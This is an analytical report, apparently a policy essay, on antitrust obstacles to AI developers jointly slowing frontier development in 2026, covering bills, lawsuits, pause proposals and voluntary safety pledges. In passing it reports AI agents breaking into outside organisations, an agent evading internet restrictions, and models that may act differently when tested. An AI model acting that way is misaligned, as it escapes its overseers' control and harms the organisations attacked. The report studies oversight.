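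Officials were sceptical of a special exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, also opposed an exemption. Khan said existing laws already covered dangerous products, and Kanter said the law did not prohibit legitimate safety cooperation. None of them promised that an agreed delay would be legal.

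*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law to cover a coordinated slowdown. In November, most of the experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance from the authorities instead. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers a different subject. *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging how companies supervise their own AI systems.

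### Would safety cooperation protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their advantage by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it competes with those companies, but critics without a competing product have made similar arguments. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. The blog AI Central argued that rules based on what the largest developers already do would cost them little, while smaller developers would have to create safety teams and audit procedures from nothing.

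The objection is strongest against common standards. A safety test costs roughly the same to run however many customers a model has, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Whoever writes a standard could reduce this effect by applying it only to models with dangerous abilities, publishing the tests and giving smaller developers a vote. These measures would not help if the leading developers chose requirements mainly because their rivals could not meet them, as the steel companies did with the safety code.

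An agreed delay in development could help or harm competition. If only the leading developers stop, smaller ones get time to catch up. A pact that covers everyone preserves the leaders' advantage and lets them sell their existing models without facing better ones. A competition authority would therefore want to know who had to stop, for how long, and who decided when development could resume.

### A bill that would allow agreed delays

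The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance about certain security risks, including distillation by hostile states, help with making weapons, and humans losing control of an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release, development or training if their purpose was to reduce those risks. Press accounts generally described the bill as covering information sharing and omitted the second exemption, which is more far-reaching.

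Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval, and the public would not see the notice. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. If two developers agreed to wait three months and an email showed that one wanted the time to finish a competing product, both might have trouble relying on the exemption. The government could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase overall risk, perhaps because a less careful developer would take the lead.

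*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, says that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal. The bill's clause on this mentions only the exemption for sharing information, so courts would have to decide how far the same limits applied to a joint delay.

Google was the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). In mid-September, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, wording that leaves some doubt about whether it was still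 in the defence bill. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export restrictions. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs do not claim in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake.

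The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no internal documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' supportive replies as acceptance. It also cites the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This last argument might alarm lawyers who advise clients to ask for permission, since the request could be used as evidence against the client.

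The plaintiffs still have to connect these statements to an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), American courts have required more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. Several executives can say that slower progress would be wise without agreeing on any limit. Lehane's confirmation of private talks helps the plaintiffs more, but he said the companies were working on safety, not that they had agreed to slow down. His phrase "several weeks" also implies that the talks began before the essay, which fits poorly with the complaint's account of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

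SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the antitrust class action and take its dispute to private arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a judge had refused to let it separate. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement. Until that is decided, their lawyers have a reason to discourage public statements about joint safety work, even though outsiders need such statements to know what the companies have promised each other.

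## Proposals to slow development together

A developer that agrees to slow down has to hold back its own products and rely on its rivals to do the same. OpenAI, then a young non-profit, made an early promise of restraint in its 2018 charter. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did, and to start helping that project.

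The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It does not specify which projects count as value-aligned, what OpenAI would have to stop doing, how much help it would owe, or who decides whether the clause applies. Presumably OpenAI would decide for itself. If Anthropic's engineers put their chance of reaching AGI within two years at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%, OpenAI could keep competing in good faith. The clause is also hard to apply when several developers are about equally close to AGI.

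It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026). The new principles instead mention working with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact. Because OpenAI has neither repeated nor withdrawn the promise, a competitor would be unwise to plan around it.

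### A pause after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more concrete arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It starts from a test result instead of a forecast, and has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
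4. Developers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose Company A finds that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. It stops training the model and postpones its release. Company B is training a model with similar programming skills, so it pauses that run but continues its work on speech recognition. Both companies study how the ability arose. Company A resumes training once skilled attackers have repeatedly failed to get past the model's new safeguards.

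A shared pause makes it easier for A to admit that its model failed, because A no longer falls behind B by doing so. But a company that is already behind may welcome the leader's failure and exaggerate its importance, while the leader has a reason to avoid any test it might fail. A narrow definition of "related" work could also let B continue nearly the same training under another name, while a broad one could let a single bad result stop much of the industry.

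Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. A developer that hides a failed test faces no such pressure, because the public doesn't know about the failure.

In another version, developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause, so each knows what the others have promised. But competitors would be agreeing to limit output, and Alaga and Schuett themselves identify antitrust law as an important obstacle. Developers would also have to find out whether a rival had concealed a failed test.

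A single auditor could examine all the models instead, and every developer would agree to pause if any model failed. This would make results comparable and failures harder to hide. However, one mistake by the auditor could stop several companies at once, and the developers would still need an agreement.

Finally, a law could require developers to run the tests and pause if they discover dangerous abilities. Competitors would then not need to agree among themselves, and the law would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. However, legislators would have to write rules for tests that keep changing, and the law might not apply to developers in other countries.

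Every version of the pause depends on the test detecting the danger. In the 2025 cross-tests, some models suspected they were being tested. A model that behaves differently when tested could prevent the pause from ever starting.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic once made a similar commitment on its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions set out capability levels and the protections each one required, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not meet those requirements.

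Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix with the same title.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

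This reasoning is easy to follow, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst payoff in the decision model above. It is strongest if the company would lose most of its influence by pausing and nobody would follow its example. Yet Anthropic's wider strategy depends on rivals following good examples. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. Copying a pause requires a far greater sacrifice than copying a testing procedure, so the two positions are compatible, but they are in tension.

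Critics were more concerned about what the change did to Anthropic's credibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new policy, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One commenter replied that employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

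The more practical problem for a competitor is that a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, whereas changing a contract normally requires the other side's consent.

A conditional promise to pause, like the one Lawfare quotes, means that a developer doesn't have to pause alone. But if every developer makes the same promise, they can all keep racing without breaking it. To start a pause, they need an agreed date or a company willing to go first, and they need to know what evidence would show that the promise's condition has been met.

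### Two calls to "pace the frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

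The statement's main reason was that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. Its signatories also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the next day, it had 1,224 signatures and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not just a staff protest against managers, and OpenAI's endorsement is less surprising.

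In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to work together without waiting for the federal government. They thought that coordinating the pace of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown because, he said, AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

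Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act independently or deceive people well enough for researchers to study those dangers, as current models can. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that others could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological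 weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his essay set no numerical limit that Anthropic would observe while its competitors carried on.

The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

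In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why these same four men, who all warned of huge risks from AI, could not simply agree to stop making it more dangerous. Their public exchange in September suggests part of the answer. They agreed on the goal in less than a day, but they did not say which models they would delay, by how much or from what date.

Proposals also differ in what they would slow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a particular jurisdiction, and suggests it may be good to start with American regulation. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by calling for shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become,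 with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, describes both proposals.

To check a waiting period, someone has to confirm when the developer finished the model and whether its researchers are using it before the period ends. OpenAI's proposal needs a measure of intelligence beyond the human level, and developers would have to agree on it before anyone could check compliance with a threshold.

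### Objections to a slowdown

Amodei shares the most common worry, that China would catch up. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In his November essay, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

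The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The model considers the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

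| Situation | What the two sides do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other side hurries to catch up |
| Preemption | Both race |

The newspaper places Amodei's plan in Subversion because the plan assumes that China will not stop. According to the newspaper's account of the model, Subversion ends when the lagging country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

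There are two main replies to the worry about China. One is that a pause could include China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI's demand for an enforceable treaty. The other is that the United States has room for some delay. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

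Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, but that figure should not be applied to the November proposals. If a developer produced a new generation every six months and stopped all work for 60 to 90 days each time, its cycle would become a third to a half longer. Amodei's proposal would slow development less than this, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but the slowdown could still be well above 2%.

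President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. If the winner took everything, developers and countries would have very little reason to slow down. But in the Leuven model, the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning, so a country could win the race and still lose more than it gained.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a product without an agreement. It is weaker evidence that companies would accept delays long enough to lose their place in the market, which they have a reason to avoid.

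Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. His argument explains why companies might ask for rules, but it also strengthens the suspicion that they are acting out of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised the familiar objection that such rules protect the leading companies. Sacks was especially concerned about the makers of small custom models.

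Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. A commercial motive would not make Amodei's warnings false, but it would give other developers good reason to examine what Anthropic gives up when nobody else has to.

### The pauses of 2026

Between August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had stopped some of their work. These pauses show how much a competitor could have found out about them, but not whether rivals would keep a joint agreement, because none was part of one.

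| Announcement | What stopped | For how long | What a competitor could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Almost nothing from outside |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Almost nothing from outside |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Cybersecurity tests involving outside systems, and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Outside partners might notice the missing tests |
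| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other work with its most capable models, described below | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Customers could notice only changes to products they used |
| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | Everyone could see whether the model appeared |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies had recently found their models attacking real organisations during tests. Each company paused in response to its own problems, and neither made its decision depend on the other.

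The wording of OpenAI's September announcement leaves its scope uncertain. According to the Press Trust of India, the company would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use lets a model search the web or execute programs, for example. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, OpenAI could continue any training that did not involve tools. If it applies only to inference, all other training had to stop. News headlines generally described a pause in training the latest models, but a competitor deciding whether to match the pause would have needed a definition of what it covered.

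The reason for OpenAI's pause was unclear. The Press Trust of India linked it to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A rival that did not know which problem OpenAI was fixing could hardly judge when it would be safe to resume.

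The August announcements came too late to help much with coordination. OpenAI was already pausing some training when it told the public, and Anthropic also reported its measures after taking them. In a joint pause, that delay would have given a cheating developer time to keep training unnoticed.

Product releases did not reveal these pauses. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. Developers finish much of the work on a model before releasing it, so a competitor watching only release dates could have concluded that development had not slowed.

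Looking at data centres from outside would not have helped much either. The New Indian Express notes that a centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A company could use the chips freed by a pause to serve more customers, leaving its power consumption almost unchanged. Without monitoring of the company's chip use, competitors would have to rely on people with inside access.

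The announcements still make it likely that both companies stopped some work. OpenAI had to admit embarrassing failures when explaining its pause, and many employees would have known if the claim was entirely invented. The amount of work stopped is far less certain, because an employee on one team may not know what another team is training.

### Has anyone slowed down together?

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to work on safety and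 security, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

The delay probably set Anthropic back. It had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, and its new shareholders had reason to want the next model soon. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time. Competitors could not learn much from the eventual release date, because technical trouble can also make a model six weeks late. Embedded evaluators could check Anthropic's training plans directly, if it gives them enough access. Zvi reports that evaluators at the leading companies have so far had less access than an employee would.

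OpenAI replied within hours with its proposal for shared limits, but press accounts mention no matching delay. As of early December 2026, no group of frontier developers had publicly announced a joint slowdown. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan found no new laws or real enforcement. By then, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases, and had concluded that only a law could make every developer comply.

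## The White House Accord and the record of earlier joint pledges

Amodei signed a voluntary agreement at the White House two months before he concluded that only a law could make every developer comply. President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

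### What the six companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
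2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with what they reveal.

The words about hacking reflect the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. If an agent in training tries to reach an outside website, a monitoring program should raise an alarm and block the attempt. The internal team might imitate such an attempt to test the alarm, and the auditor might check how staff responded to a random sample of past alarms. If staff had ignored half of them, the board committee should hear about it and demand a repair.

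Banks and listed companies have long worked in roughly this way. The National Law Review, a legal news site, calls the external auditor the most interesting part, because management is then not the only judge of its own controls. However, the accord does not name any auditors or specify their qualifications, how independent they must be, what they should test or whether anyone outside the company may read their reports. It also sets no technical standards and does not say what a board committee must do about a serious finding. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it.

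A competitor learns very little from this arrangement. Anthropic's auditor reports to Anthropic's board, and nothing in the accord gives OpenAI a right to see the report. The companies' only joint promise is to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. Otherwise, the accord is a set of six parallel promises to the public, so it does not solve the problem of how a developer can know whether its rivals are cutting corners.

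### The dates set in December

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

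On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) and CNA both quote the White House statement. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotations match CNA's where the two overlap.

| Date | What each company is to do | Strength of the wording | What outsiders could see |
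|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" | Nothing, unless somebody announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | "Agreed" | Whether the announcement appears |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "Committed" | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim" | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting |

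*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all four measures, but the White House statement, as CNA quotes it, uses the phrase only for the board meeting and words the other three more firmly. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right as far as it goes, because a promise without a date can go unfulfilled for years before anyone can call it broken.

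Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards in January, but would then be judging its own work. Faisal also points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit or for having the safeguards fully in place. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without an outsider having examined any of its controls.

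Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, a detail that CNA and Sputnik do not mention. If Faisal is right, the arrangement needs some adjustment, because Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not among the Forum's six members, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign.

### What became of the 2023 pledges

The accord follows similar pledges made in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined later. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, let third parties report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society,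 and use AI on major social problems.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed scoring scheme and only what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

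A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection their scheme asked for. The company may still protect its weights and have good reasons not to disclose how. Some signatories, such as the data analysis company Palantir, mainly build products around other companies' models, so they have fewer weights of their own to protect. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that an earlier review by MIT Technology Review found progress on cybersecurity and insider threats. Both findings can be true if companies did some of the work but published few details.

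High scores need the same caution, because a company can publish a long account of its red-teaming and still have done it badly. A kept promise also doesn't show that the pledge achieved anything. FedScoop notes that it isn't clear whether the companies did the work only because of the pledge. Finding out would require comparing them with similar companies that never signed, but nearly all the large American developers had signed by 2024. The study is better evidence about disclosure than about safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies which make public commitments also publish verifiable accounts of how they are meeting them.

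The 2023 pledges also show that when a government changes, it can become unclear who will follow up on promises made at the White House. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The accord has the same weakness because it relies on the attention of one administration and its task force.

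### Seoul and Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Unlike most earlier pledges, this one had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

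METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, which leaves eight signatories without one. Anyone can check this without inside access by looking on the companies' websites. A deadline can make a pledge easier to check. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. Outsiders noticed at once when it missed that deadline, and it published the framework in August.

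The promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue development. But Anthropic could argue that it has only changed its view of which risks are tolerable, which the text allows. Counting published frameworks therefore checks only the part of the Seoul pledge that is easier to verify.

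Governments and companies made another set of commitments on 9 November 2026, at a remote meeting called by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to a summary of the French presidency's communiqué (Libnanews, 2026), developers promised to provide information about known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

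A directory would let outsiders see which companies had submitted results and compare those results, which the White House accord does not. But the communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, and the directory's usefulness would depend heavily on who decides what is sensitive. If each developer decides, it could easily label embarrassing results as sensitive. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to take the subject to the G20, the group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which may make their results harder to compare.

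### A promise that could fail

The companies agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". A company could keep that promise by hiring a friendly consultant to read a few policy documents. The following table compares the promise with a stricter version, with illustrative details, that would make a violation clear.

| Question | December wording | A version that could fail |
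|---|---|---|
| Who is the auditor? | An external one | A named organisation that owns no part of the company, sells it no other services and stays in post until its report is out |
| What can it examine? | Not specified | Monitoring logs, test results and incident reports for all models in training or use, including unreleased ones; private interviews with staff |
| By when? | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Named by 31 December 2026; first assessment complete by 30 April 2027 and a new one every six months |
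| What does the public learn? | Not specified | The auditor's own summary within 30 days, listing the controls it tested, the failures it found and the records it did not get |
| What is a breach? | Not specified | A missed date, a refused request for records, or a serious fault that remains 60 days after the auditor reported it |

The auditor also needs a pass mark, because "robust" controls could mean almost anything. A company could promise, for example, that its monitoring will catch at least 18 of 20 simulated break-ins that the auditor stages without warning. If it caught only 12, neither the company's managers nor its rivals could reasonably dispute that it had failed. Luck could still affect the result of 20 trials, so the auditor would have to repeat the exercise and vary the break-ins so that staff could not prepare for them.

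Stricter wording has drawbacks. Detailed reports of a failed control could help an attacker, so the auditor might publish the number of failures first and the details only after the repair. A company may also meet a numerical target while neglecting what the target leaves out. Companies might also refuse to sign. Six rivals agreed to one page of general promises in September, but they might have needed months to agree on the terms in the table above. A workable compromise would be to sign the general text and settle the missing details by an agreed date. The December meeting began to settle the deadlines, but not access or publication.

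### How a voluntary pledge can acquire force

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Breaking it could later carry a legal or financial penalty in several ways.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. Under American consumer law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. Companies don't have to publish safety promises, but a company that publishes one and doesn't keep it may be breaking the law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this makes the accord partly enforceable, even though it is formally self-regulation.

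The FTC's enforcement of privacy promises offers a precedent. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about what happened to their data, and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. As this case suggests, the process can be slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the heavy penalty comes only if the company breaks a later order.

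The wording of the accord both helps and hinders such a case. It ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is fairly definite. Zuckerberg then wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. An FTC lawyer could use this as evidence that the companies meant the promise to influence the public. But the lawyer would also have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word with no agreed meaning. The easiest case would be against a company that claimed to have hired an independent auditor and had not. A case over board meetings would be close to impossible to win, because the lawyer would have to prove that the company had never aimed to hold one.

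Deception law also applies only to companies that make promises. Microsoft did not sign the accord, so the accord creates no such risk for it. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less next time or to use vaguer words.

The FTC began investigating AI developers weeks before the accord was signed, so its inquiry is not an attempt to enforce the accord. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Central writes that the inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about a series of incidents, and that the FTC planned to demand documents and testimony from both companies and from METR, which had examined some of those incidents. The inquiry shows that the agency can obtain evidence that competitors and the public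 never see. But companies have a reason to show outside evaluators less if investigators can obtain the evaluators' notes.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-leads the task force that set the December dates, so he will probably know early if a company misses one. But suing the company might embarrass him, because his own task force manages the scheme.

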